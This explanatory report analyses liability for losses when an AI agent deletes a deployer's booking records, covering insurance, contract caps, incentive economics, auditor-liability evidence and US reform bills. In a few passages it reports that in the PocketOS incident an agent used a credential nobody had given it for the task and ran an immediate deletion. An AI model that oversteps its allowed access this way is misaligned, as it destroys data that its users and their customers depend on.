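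#### One claim or two hundred

A policy that covers the deletion may still pay nothing if the insurer treats each customer's loss as a separate claim, because each loss could fall below the deductible. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan warn that an AI tool's repeated error could count as one claim, with a single limit and deductible, or as many claims.

Suppose the deployer has $1 million of cover with a $10,000 deductible, the part of each claim it must pay itself. If the 200 claims of $3,000 count as one, the insurer pays $590,000. If they count separately, each is smaller than the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. When claims are larger, counting them as one can leave part of the loss uninsured, because a single limit applies to the total. A vendor with the same policy that owed $2.4 million would then have only $1 million of cover.

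#### Policies for agent failures

The new AI policies vary in what they cover. HSB, part of the insurance group Munich Re, offers one for small businesses that mostly restores the coverage the new exclusions remove. It lists bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. Its examples are a cleaning robot that hits a customer, a sprinkler that soaks customers' belongings, and a copyright claim. None of the listed categories clearly includes a customer's lost bookings.

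Other products come closer. AIUC insures vendors and their customers for harm caused by agents, and charges less for safer systems. ElevenLabs, which supplies voice agents, announced that it was the first company with a policy based on AIUC-1. Counterpart covers professional errors caused by a business's own AI tools or someone else's, according to a press release on InsuranceNewsNet. Cowbell offers cyber insurance of up to $10 million that expressly includes AI incidents, and in November 2026 it launched a separate liability policy for small businesses that use agents, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026).

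PYMNTS reports that standalone AI policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million, with annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. A $3 million loss is therefore insurable in principle. But a vendor whose liability to this deployer is capped at $60,000 has little reason to buy that much cover unless it expects courts to let third parties sue it. No general rule requires vendors to buy this insurance, although some reformers want to make it compulsory.

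A rental business can also buy its own insurance before an agent fails. Some cyber policies cover income lost because a supplier's system failed, usually after a waiting period of several hours. Such a policy would pay without proof of negligence.

### The final account of the booking example

If the deployer can pay and every cap holds, the $3 million loss falls as follows:

| Who bears the loss | All 200 businesses | Per business | Share |
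|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor, by reimbursing the deployer | $60,000 | $300 | 2% |
| Deployer, after that reimbursement | $540,000 | $2,700 | 18% |
| Rental businesses | $2,400,000 | $12,000 | 80% |

The rental businesses collect $600,000, or 20% of what they lost, before legal costs. They bear the remaining $2.4 million in losses unless a tort or statutory claim succeeds or they have their own insurance.

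If the businesses won the whole $2.4 million from the vendor in a class action and the lawyers took a third, each business would receive another $8,000. With the deployer's $3,000, each would have recovered $11,000 of its original $15,000. The vendor would have paid out as much as the deployer pays it in fees over 40 years.

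## What liability does to a vendor's incentives

In the booking example, the vendor pays $60,000 towards a $3 million loss that its agent caused. This hurts the rental businesses, but economists worry more about its effect on the vendor. A company that pays 2% of the damage may spend too little on preventing it, while one that had to pay for all of it might spend more on precautions than they are worth, or stop selling a useful product.

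### When a safeguard pays

In the usual economic model, a company buys a safeguard if it costs less than the liability it avoids. Herbosch (2025) applies this model to AI agents in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, but accepts that companies also care about ethics and reputation.

This example ignores reputation for now and assumes the agent has a 10% chance each year of wiping the deployer's records, instead of the 1% assumed earlier. For $100,000 a year, the vendor could employ people to check risky commands before they run, which would cut the chance to 2%. The rental businesses' expected loss would fall from $300,000 a year (10% of $3 million) to $60,000. The vendor's $100,000 would save them $240,000, so the safeguard looks well worth buying.

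The vendor's own expected liability is only 10% of its $60,000 cap, or $6,000 a year. The safeguard would reduce that to $1,200. The vendor declines it because the $4,800 saving is too small to justify the expense.

| What each failure costs the vendor | What the safeguard saves it each year | Does it buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (its cap) | $4,800 | No |
| $600,000 (everything the deployer owes its customers) | $48,000 | No |
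| $1,250,000 | $100,000 | Breaks even |
| $3,000,000 (the customers' whole loss) | $240,000 | Yes |

The vendor buys the safeguard only if each failure costs it more than $1.25 million, so even a promise to cover the deployer's whole $600,000 liability would not be enough to justify the purchase.

A larger vendor might decide differently. If the safeguard were software that protected every deployer at no extra cost, a vendor with 21 deployers like this one would save $100,800 a year, so it would buy the safeguard despite the cap. But it would refuse a better version costing $200,000, even though the safeguard saves those deployers' customers about $5 million, because it bears only 2% of the loss and will spend at most two cents for each dollar it saves them.

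Without the cap, either negligence or strict liability could give the vendor reason to buy the safeguard. Under negligence, a court would probably find it careless to omit a $100,000 precaution that prevents $240,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the vendor also pays for the failures that still happen, so it has a reason to consider how widely it sells a risky agent. Under negligence, a vendor that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for those failures, and the rental businesses bear the remaining $60,000 a year.

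All this assumes that the customers sue and win. If they won compensation after only one failure in four, the vendor would expect to pay $750,000 per failure and would decline the safeguard under either rule. In *Common-Law Economic Torts*, the American judge and legal economist Posner (2006) describes a remedy for wrongs that often go unpunished. The court divides the loss by the chance that the victim sues and wins, which here would give an award of $12 million. He also accepts extra damages where the total loss is large but no single victim has enough at stake to sue, as in the booking example. However, courts don't normally award punitive damages for ordinary carelessness.

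### What reputation adds

A vendor whose agent wipes a database may lose customers even if its contract limits its liability. With a $60,000 cap, the vendor in the example would buy the safeguard only if it expected each failure to cost it at least another $1.19 million in lost profit, roughly a year's fees from 20 deployers of this size.

The PocketOS incident shows that publicity can have an effect. Without a court order, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the deletion route the agent had used. SpaceX reportedly completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, the agent's vendor, less than four months after the deletion. The sale doesn't show how many customers Cursor lost, but it suggests that one famous failure need not ruin a vendor.

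Reputation works best when buyers hear about failures and know whom to blame. The rental businesses may never learn which vendor supplied the agent, and a private settlement or arbitration keeps other deployers from hearing about the failure. Lawsuits help publicize failures. *Auditors' Reputational Damage and Audit Clients' Cost of Debt* reports that banks charge borrowers higher interest after someone sues the borrowers' auditor over an alleged audit failure, and that the effect lasts up to two years. If customers have no claim against a vendor, buyers also lose that source of information.

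### Losses that are another firm's gain

The calculation so far treats the rental businesses' $3 million as a loss to society. William Bishop challenged this kind of assumption in a 1982 article on economic loss. When one firm can't serve its customers, they often go to a competitor, so part of the first firm's loss is the competitor's gain.

Posner, who credits Bishop with most of the economic points, illustrates the argument with a crane that falls on the pavement outside a shop. The shop has to close, but its lost profit is a private cost, because its customers buy from other shops, which earn the profit instead. Repairing the pavement is a social cost, because nobody gains from the damage.

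Suppose rival rental companies pick up two thirds of the profit on the lost bookings. The 200 businesses still lose $3 million, but rivals gain $2 million, so the social loss is $1 million. The safeguard then avoids $80,000 of social loss a year but costs $100,000, so the vendor is right not to buy it, even if its reason is selfish.

This argument depends on spare capacity, as Posner acknowledges. If the agent wipes the records in a quiet week in February, rivals can rent out idle cars at little extra cost. On a holiday weekend, they may have no idle cars, or have to pay to bring some in from other cities. Some drivers would then get no car, and the $3 million doesn't include their losses.

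Small changes in the figures can also reverse the result. The safeguard is worth buying if the social loss exceeds $1.25 million, so rivals must pick up less than about 58% of the lost profit. The social loss also includes emergency work, because nobody else gains from the hours staff spend rebuilding bookings. If each of the 200 businesses spent $1,500 on that work, the social loss would rise to $1.3 million and the safeguard would again be worth its cost.

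*The core of pure economic loss* (2007) objects more generally that most cases of pure economic loss do involve a loss to society, once the analysis includes the costs of idle resources and spare capacity. Cars that stand idle because their bookings have vanished are wasted. A rival that keeps ten spare cars pays for them all year, and the profit it earns when a competitor fails partly covers that cost. The paper adds that compensation may be due even when society loses nothing, because the victim may have paid someone for protection. A rental business could argue that it paid the deployer partly to keep its bookings safe.

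Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop qualified his points so heavily that his main argument could be unclear. Rizzo also thought that Bishop did not sufficiently separate explaining the law from defending it. That distinction matters here because a court that rejects every claim for pure economic loss will also reject those where the social loss is large.

Bussani, Palmer and Parisi, in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, would limit liability to the social loss, which they define as everyone's losses minus everyone's gains. In the example, the vendor would owe $1 million in total, or $5,000 to each rental business. This rule would be hard to apply in practice, because a court would struggle to find out what unnamed competitors earned from the bookings. Bussani and colleagues also reject the argument that liability should be limited because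 it might ruin the defendant. They think a company should normally bear the full social cost of what it does, however large, but they accept the cost of running the courts as a reason to exclude some claims.

Bishop's argument is therefore good reason to doubt that $3 million is the right amount of liability, but a much weaker defence of $60,000, which would be right only if rivals gained 98% of what the rental businesses lost.

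### Passing liability back through contracts

The vendor might buy the safeguard without a change in the law if the people the safeguard protects were willing to pay. Each rental business bears $12,000 of its own loss, so cutting the chance of failure by eight percentage points is worth $960 a year to it, more than the safeguard's cost of $500 per rental business. If the deployer raised its subscription from $3,000 to $3,500 and passed the extra money to the vendor, everyone would be better off.

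For this to happen, the rental businesses would have to know roughly how often the agent fails and believe that the safeguard works, but they have no reliable figures for either. A deployer that raised its price by a sixth to pay for a safety feature that customers can't see might lose them to a cheaper competitor.

The deployer is better placed to judge the vendor, but it bears only $540,000 of each failure after the vendor's reimbursement. The safeguard is therefore worth $43,200 a year to the deployer, plus whatever it would save in lost customers. If the deployer's own liability caps were invalid and it could pay the full $3 million, the safeguard would be worth $235,200 to it. The deployer could then pay the vendor to install the safeguard, or insist on an indemnity large enough to make the vendor want it. Contracts can thus pass liability back to the vendor, but only if each company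 in the chain is liable for enough and can pay.

Posner generally prefers contracts to tort claims for this kind of loss. If a lawyer's contract let intended heirs sue over a mistake in a will, the lawyer would charge more, and the client could decide whether the protection was worth the price. But he makes an exception for a worker who loses a job over a false drug test, because the employer has little reason to demand a more careful laboratory. The deployer has more reason to demand care, because it suffers when its software loses customers' bookings, but most of the financial loss still falls on the customers.

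Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests that AI systems could negotiate the terms for each use of an agent, including compensation for outsiders. A florist might get a generous indemnity and a hospital a narrower one, because the hospital's use is riskier. Vendors that took part would be protected from tort claims. A reader replied that this misses the main problem, because outsiders have agreed to nothing and the terms they would accept depend on what they could otherwise claim in tort. The objection is a good one, because a vendor has little reason to pay the rental businesses to give up a claim they probably don't have.

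### Vendors that can't pay, and vendors that are too careful

A $3 million court judgment has little effect on a vendor that owns much less. A start-up with $800,000 in assets and no insurance can lose only that amount, so the safeguard saves it at most $64,000 a year, and the start-up declines to adopt it. Bankruptcy in effect caps the start-up's liability, even though its customers never agreed to a cap.

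Insurance can restore the incentive if the insurer checks for the safeguard and charges less when it is in place. But the start-up may not want to buy $3 million of cover. Without the safeguard, a fair premium would be about $300,000 a year, while the start-up's expected loss from its own assets is only $80,000. This reluctance is one of the main arguments for making insurance compulsory.

Liability can also make a vendor too careful. If rivals pick up two thirds of the lost bookings but a court awards the full $3 million, the vendor will spend $100,000 on a safeguard that saves society only $80,000, and it might pay nearly $240,000. Some vendors would leave the market instead. With full strict liability, the safeguard and the remaining failures would cost the vendor $160,000 a year, so it would have to charge this deployer about $214,000 instead of $60,000 to earn the same profit. Losing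 that sale would be good if the agent did more harm than good, but bad if most of the "harm" was business moving to competitors.

Posner adds that a company that can't predict its liability doesn't know how much to spend on safety, and an insurer may not be able to price the risk. This is less of a problem for a vendor that asks its deployers about their customers.

#### The deployer's own precautions

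The vendor's $100,000 team may not be the cheapest way to prevent the loss. Suppose the deployer could keep a separate daily backup for $20,000 a year and restore the records before anyone missed a booking. The deployer would buy the backup even under the existing caps, because it expects to lose $54,000 a year without it (10% of $540,000).

If the vendor had to cover the whole loss regardless of the deployer's conduct, the deployer would have much less reason to keep backups. Economists therefore usually want a careless deployer to bear part of the loss, as it already does under American rules on dividing fault. A similar argument applies to a rental business that could download its bookings each night, even though it has no control over the agent.

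### Herbosch's case for adjusting existing law

In a longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues against treating AI agents as so new that they need a separate body of law. Developers can usually reduce the risk most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices, just as makers of other products can. (The article mostly treats the vendor and the model developer as one company.)

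Herbosch distinguishes people who choose to rely on an agent from people who don't. A client who replaces a lawyer with an AI tool has made a choice, but a patient may not even know that a doctor used AI to read a scan. Making the patient bear the loss achieves nothing, because the patient could not have done anything differently. Herbosch therefore wants developers to be strictly liable, with two exceptions:

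- A deployer should bear the loss if it resulted from the deployer's own informed and voluntary decision.
- Society should bear part of the loss if the agent brings large benefits to people who don't pay for it. Safer self-driving cars, for example, protect cyclists as well as the cars' owners. Insurance schemes or subsidies could spread the cost.

Deployers would be liable only for carelessness, but the more they knew, the stricter the standard would be. A doctor who used a simple tool after clear warnings about its error rate would face something close to strict liability. This would give the developer a reason to be frank about its agent's weaknesses.

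Existing product liability law falls short of this because courts mostly treat a bad AI output as a design defect and judge a design by whether it was reasonable. Herbosch suggests treating inadequate training as a manufacturing defect, which carries strict liability. Courts could instead apply the reasonable alternative design test more strictly and ask whether the task needed AI at all.

Herbosch would consider extending a rule from medical malpractice to cases where nobody can tell whether more care would have prevented the harm. The rule awards damages in proportion to the probability that more care would have prevented it. If better testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing the deletion, a rental business would receive 40% of $15,000, or $6,000.

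The incentive argument is convincing, but these adjustments would do little for the rental businesses. Herbosch points out that product liability excludes economic harm, and reclassifying bad training as a manufacturing defect would not change that. Training may not be the main problem either, since at PocketOS a powerful token and a command that deleted data immediately contributed as much to the damage as the model's bad guess. The exception for wider benefits also seems a poor fit for booking software, because the people who benefit are mostly the ones who pay for it.

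### What happened when states changed auditors' liability

No study appears to have measured how liability to a deployer's customers affects AI vendors. The closest evidence concerns auditors. American states have differed for decades on whether lenders and suppliers can sue an auditor they never hired, so researchers can compare companies in states that changed their rule with companies in states that didn't, before and after the change.

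The most direct evidence comes from going-concern reports, in which an auditor warns that a client may not survive. According to *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013), auditors were more likely to issue these warnings about financially distressed clients from states where auditors faced more liability. After California and New Jersey restricted that liability, in 1992 and 1995 respectively, the warnings became significantly less common there than in other states. California's restriction came from the *Bily* decision, which stopped outsiders from suing auditors for ordinary negligence.

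*The effect of auditor litigation risk on clients' access to bank debt* (Chy, De Franco and Su, 2021) examined states that increased auditors' liability. Companies there corrected their published accounts less often, which suggests that the accounts contained fewer errors. They also received more and larger bank loans and paid less to borrow. *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting* (2012) tested whether auditors in stricter states made insurers report more cautiously, using 3,107 observations of the money that single-state insurers set aside for claims between 1993 and 2004. It describes its results as the first evidence that state liability standards affect auditors' behaviour.

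*Third-party auditor liability risk and trade credit policies* (Kyiu, Tawiah and colleagues, 2025) estimates how auditors' liability affects trade credit, which a company receives when a supplier delivers goods and waits for payment. The study uses 82,773 yearly observations of listed American companies from 1960 to 2005, a period when courts in 22 states expanded auditors' liability. Trade credit averaged 9.8% of a company's assets, and it rose by about half a percentage point, or roughly 5% of that average, when liability expanded. The two cuts in liability, in California and New Jersey, had no significant effect, but two states are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

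Kyiu and colleagues estimated that better reporting, as they measured it, explained well under a tenth of that increase. Suppliers may have lent more partly because they could now sue the auditor if something went wrong. If so, the right to sue worked more as insurance for suppliers than as an incentive for auditors to audit better. However, the measure of reporting quality is rough and may miss some improvements.

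Greater caution does not always improve audits. *There's No Place Like Home*, which was not about liability, found that smaller audit firms were up to 6% more likely to issue first-time warnings that a client might fail if such warnings had recently been common in their state. These firms raised more false alarms but did not miss fewer failing companies. *Collateral Damage*, by Jiu, Lin and colleagues, found that when auditors facing more liability became stricter about accounting adjustments, clients changed their business operations to improve their reported earnings. Many clients also switched to one of the four largest audit firms.

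Something similar could happen with agents. A liable vendor might make its agent ask permission so often that staff approve everything without reading it, or deployers might switch to a free agent with no solvent company behind it.

#### Liability on the client's side

Mayberry, Park and Zhang (2024), in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied a rule that limits when an auditor sued by outsiders can blame its client's carelessness. States that reject the rule leave more of the liability with the client. According to Temple University's (2025) summary of the results for 2000 to 2015, companies had to correct their accounts less often when states rejected the rule. They also paid higher audit fees, which suggests that they bought better audits.

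This gives some support to the idea that liability can pass between companies through contracts. A deployer that bore more of its customers' losses might likewise pay its vendor for a safer agent. It also supports Herbosch's view that the vendor should not be the only company at risk of loss.

#### How far the comparison goes

The auditor studies test almost the same legal change the rental businesses want, a right to sue for financial loss without a contract. They show that this right can change a supplier's behaviour even when the supplier already has clients, contracts and a reputation to protect.

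But auditors sell information that outsiders read and rely on, so the evidence about them applies better to an agent that gives false answers than to one that deletes records. Auditors also work to detailed professional standards, which help them predict what a court will consider careless, and the largest firms can pay substantial judgments. A young AI vendor may have neither the standards nor the money. An auditor can also respond to greater liability by adding a warning to a report, whereas a vendor might have to redesign its agent or refuse some customers.

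The studies measured warnings, corrected accounts and borrowing, not the losses that better audits prevented. They are some evidence that greater liability would lead vendors to take more care, but they can't show whether a vendor would or should buy a particular $100,000 safeguard.

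## Choosing a reform

Under existing law, the rental businesses in the booking example bear 80% of a loss they did nothing to cause. Academics and legislators have proposed many ways to change this, from a new duty of care to a compensation fund. Four questions help to compare them:

1. Who gets paid? Many proposals help injured people but not a company that lost only money.
2. Can the payer prevent the failure? A vendor can add a safeguard and a deployer can keep backups, but a taxpayer can do neither.
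3. Can the payer estimate its total liability and insure it? A vendor that can't may charge too much or stop selling the agent.
4. What does the system cost to run? A process that costs $20,000 a claim is useless for a $15,000 loss.

### Changes that judges could make

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new AI rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But Eastland also reports that few precedents settle who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes, or how careful its developer has to be. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) supports relying on liability but argues that the law needs three changes first.

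Ramakrishnan's detailed plan for judges would give the victim of a fraudulent agent a better claim than someone who trusted the escaped parrot's share tips.

He would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing financial loss, and even a general duty to avoid enabling fraud, which would let victims routinely sue a programming teacher whose pupil later became an online fraudster.

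His best precedent is Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners (2023). New York's highest court let a foundation sue an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who had defrauded the foundation of about $25 million. A dissenting judge called this a textbook case of pure economic loss, but the majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that the employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer is even more closely connected to its agent's fraud than the bank was to its employee's, because the developer made the agent.

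He also relies on leading developers' promises to governments that they will guard against such behaviour. Governments may have held back from regulating partly because of these promises. This argument is weaker against a vendor that builds on someone else's model and has promised governments nothing. Ramakrishnan suggests that other companies in the supply chain might owe narrower duties.

#### Whether the duty covers an honest deletion

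The agent in the booking example deleted the records by mistake. Read literally, the proposed duty could still cover this, because conversion is an intentional tort and an honest mistake is no defence to it. But the rental businesses would have to show that the records belonged to them. If they could show that, they could already argue that the vendor damaged their property, so the new duty would add little. Ramakrishnan also describes his target as conduct like "serious human wrongdoing", which hardly describes an engineer accidentally wiping the wrong database.

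Hacking is a closer comparison if the agent used a password that nobody had given it for the task, as at PocketOS. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an agent repeatedly enters a company's database, and the company has to spend money to understand the threat. He suggests a court could base a duty on the federal hacking statute. The rental businesses would need the court to go further, because the agent entered the deployer's system, not theirs.

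Ramakrishnan briefly offers a broader alternative that would help them more. Courts could require developers to take care not to cause financial loss by releasing an agent that violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. Most people would expect an agent fixing a login problem to leave the live database alone. But everyone else who depends on the same bookings would expect this too, so a court would still have to limit the duty, perhaps to the deployer's direct customers.

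#### Proving carelessness from the malfunction

Ramakrishnan's second proposal is a malfunction doctrine. A claimant who showed that an agent had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. In a bolder version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

An agent would count as malfunctioning if it did something seriously unlawful by human standards or violated a clear safety expectation. An accidental deletion easily meets the second test, so a business with a $15,000 claim might not have to pay for an expert witness. Ramakrishnan adds that independent experts may be hard to find, since many outside testers used to work for the leading AI companies and still depend on those companies for access to their models.

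A vendor could object that jurors who hear only about the failure may find a company liable even though it took every sensible precaution. The doctrine also does not establish a duty of care, so a court that thought the vendor owed the rental businesses no duty would dismiss their claim without considering the malfunction.

#### Discouraging vendors from looking for problems

Ramakrishnan warns that any form of liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their products. For example, a vendor that tests its agent for accidental deletions and finds several has created evidence that it knew of the danger, and it would have no such evidence to hand over if it had never run the test.

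He suggests that legislatures could require extra damages from a liable developer that failed to look for the harm, failed to report it or did not hire independent auditors. He doubts this would be enough, and wants independent experts or officials to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. A developer's failure to find or report harm seems less serious for deleted bookings than for the catastrophic risks he has in mind, because a business notices missing bookings whatever the vendor discloses.

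#### Vicarious liability

Some scholars would hold companies liable whenever their AI systems do something that would be a tort if a person did it. This would extend vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness, so the victim wouldn't have to prove the company itself was careless. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have applied a similar rule to protect people who had not used the AI system, but it did not pass that year.

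Vicarious liability would cover the fraudulent agent, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would produce odd results in other cases. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, the model arguably acted reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability for its own mistake.

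Courts would also need a standard of care for models. They could compare a medical model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but once nearly all doctors use the same model, it will always meet the standard.

Treating the agent like a human engineer would not help the rental businesses in most states. If an engineer working for the vendor had accidentally wiped the records, the vendor would be vicariously liable only if the engineer had committed a tort against the rental businesses. In those states, the engineer would owe them no duty because they lost only money.

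#### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024 under Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. The Institute is drafting principles, which recommend what the law should be, because courts have decided too few AI cases to support a Restatement.

The argument for the project is that shared principles could help judges in different states reach consistent answers. Sceptics can reply that settling principles is risky while the technology is changing quickly. The project initially focused mainly on physical harm, so it may offer little guidance on lost bookings. As of early December 2026, the institute does not appear to have published a final version, and courts would not have to follow one.

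### Bills in Congress and the states

A legislature could give the rental businesses a right to sue. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued for legislation in a statement to senators, saying that courts may respond slowly because they can decide only the cases in front of them.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, comes close to what the rental businesses need. It defines harm to include "financial or reputational injury". It makes a developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the claimant had no contract with it. A "developer" is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so the vendor and the model developer could both be liable.

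The bill would also make small claims more practical. Claimants could seek reasonable lawyers' fees, and in some cases a court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. This inference resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

But the section on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. This may be a drafting mistake, because the bill's definition of "person" includes companies and one of its headings refers to "harm to business or consumer". A court might not correct it, because in Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority (2012) the Supreme Court held that "individual" in another statute meant a human being. A sole trader who rents out cars could therefore probably sue for $15,000, while a rental company with the same loss probably couldn't. Congress could fix this by adding "business" to the list.

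The bill would shift most of the liability it covers to the developer. A deployer would be liable if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, as long as the developer was a party and could pay. This puts the cost on the company that can redesign the agent, but gives the deployer less reason to keep backups. The bill also would not cap total liability. If one faulty update affected 100 deployers like the one in the booking example, the developer could owe $300 million.

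Senator Durbin argues that lawsuits would force AI companies to design their products with safety in mind (press release, Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). His main concern is chatbots that harm children. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog on product liability, objects that the bill's findings seem to rely on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable.

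The U.S. Senate bill, *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025 and has not become law. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Durbin is retiring, so another senator would have to lead a new attempt.

#### Other federal proposals

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act has a similar structure. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the bill would also cover financial harm and make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable.

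Members of Congress from both parties have since proposed narrower rules for agents:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A deletion is plainly unintended. It is less clear that it would count as an action "against" the rental businesses, since the agent acted on the deployer's database.
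- The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is a discussion draft that Representative Lori Trahan released on 7 October 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports.
- A bill by Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, under both civil and criminal law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill. It would help the rental businesses only if a court treated the deletion as hacking, although the deployer had let the agent into its systems.

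None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

A "light-touch" federal policy framework, as summarised by The Fulcrum, takes the opposing position. It urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could lead to excessive lawsuits, and it would also protect developers when a third party misuses their tools. That protection would not apply in the booking example, because nobody misused the agent.

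#### Model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. The first would treat advanced AI models as products under a state's existing product liability law. That law usually excludes pure economic loss, so classifying the models as products would not by itself help the rental businesses. The second would impose strict liability for catastrophic harms, and $3 million in lost bookings is unlikely to qualify as catastrophic.

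Critics usually object that strict liability discourages innovation. The Institute for Law & AI answers in a commentary that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because a developer pays for the harm but doesn't collect all the benefits its model brings to others. The developer may therefore hold back a model that would do more good than harm.

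### Limits on caps and waivers

The rental businesses already have a contract with the deployer, so a legislature could help them by restricting the deployer's cap on liability. The businesses would not need a new duty of care or proof of how the vendor tested its agent. Supporters of such restrictions argue that small customers cannot negotiate these terms. Opponents point out that some customers prefer a cheap service with little protection.

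The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability for the harms it covers. The bill doesn't define "unreasonably", and a court might decide that this rule doesn't apply to an ordinary contract claim over lost service.

A fixed minimum would be easier to predict. Suppose a law prohibited caps below five years' fees. The deployer's cap would rise from $3,000 to $15,000 per customer, which would cover each rental business's whole loss. The vendor's cap would rise too, but only from $60,000 to $300,000. The deployer would owe $3 million, recover a tenth of that from the vendor and probably go bankrupt.

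The deployer would need a cap of 50 years' fees in its vendor contract to pass on the whole $3 million. A law that applied the same multiple of fees to every contract would therefore leave most of the loss with the deployer. Tying the vendor's minimum to what the deployer owes its own customers would work better.

A reform should also address indemnities, because a vendor that loses in court might use one to recover the damages from the deployer. The Future of Life Institute would void business contracts that shift an advanced model developer's liability to others. Its strict liability bill would bar liability waivers and forced arbitration. These rules would protect smaller companies from model developers, but they might not apply to a vendor that uses another company's model.

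### Compulsory insurance

Most American states require drivers to carry liability insurance so that they can pay the people they injure. A similar requirement for vendors would protect customers when a start-up has no assets to pay them, and insurers could reward careful vendors with lower premiums.

But if the vendor owes the rental businesses no duty, even a $3 million policy pays them nothing. Compulsory insurance can therefore support a new right to sue, but it can't replace that right.

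Insurers have little experience of agent failures and already worry about mass claims. If they refused to sell cover at a reasonable price, the requirement would effectively ban the sale of agents. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring only moderate cover. If the policy covered $1 million per failure and the yearly chance of failure were 1%, expected claims for this deployer would be $10,000 a year, a sixth of what it pays the vendor. After a failure, each rental business could receive up to $5,000.

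### A no-fault compensation fund

A fund could pay the rental businesses without anyone having to prove carelessness or a defect. The United States runs one for people injured by certain vaccines, paid for by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Ramakrishnan cites Jin Yoshikawa's proposal for no-fault insurance against injuries caused by AI, but the proposal covers only personal injuries.

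A fund is attractive to claimants because it can pay quickly and does not depend on the vendor being solvent. But if the yearly chance of failure is 1%, covering the full loss would take half of what the deployer pays for the agent, before administrative costs, so a fund would probably pay only part of each loss.

A flat levy would also make careful vendors subsidise careless ones. The fund could charge a higher rate to vendors with more failures, or sue a careless vendor to recover what it paid out. Claims would be harder to check than many injury claims, because a business could blame the agent for losses it would have had anyway. A fixed payment for emergency work would be easier to run than compensation for all lost profits.

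### Immunity in return for audits or disclosure

Some reforms would protect developers from lawsuits if they meet safety conditions. Supporters argue that developers would know what the law expects and that outside checks can catch problems before anyone is harmed. Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that it gives developers an incentive to avoid looking for risks, and immunity reduces that incentive.

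Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act takes this approach to AI products that licensed professionals use. PYMNTS reports that a developer would have to publish the model's main design specifications and a model card, which describes the model's abilities and limits. According to the U.S. Senate text, the immunity would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. The Act would probably not affect the booking example, because neither programmers nor rental clerks usually need a professional licence.

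Illinois's SB 3444 would cover much larger disasters. It would protect developers of advanced models from liability for harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would have to publish safety reports. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would require a developer to explain "whether and how" it will use third parties to assess risks, so a developer could apparently comply without an outside audit. As of early December 2026, neither bill appears to have become law.

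California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, came closer to exchanging audits for protection from liability. Under the original version, state-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled that year.

Opponents fear that developers would do only what the certificate requires. The Institute for Law & AI raises a similar objection to safety-plan rules, arguing that AI companies should ask how to make their systems safe, not "what boxes they have to check". Immunity would also leave the rental businesses worse off if it removed the few claims they have. A more balanced version would cap an audited vendor's liability, but only if the vendor carried insurance that paid third parties up to the cap.

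### Two laws that already cover financial loss

#### The Oil Pollution Act

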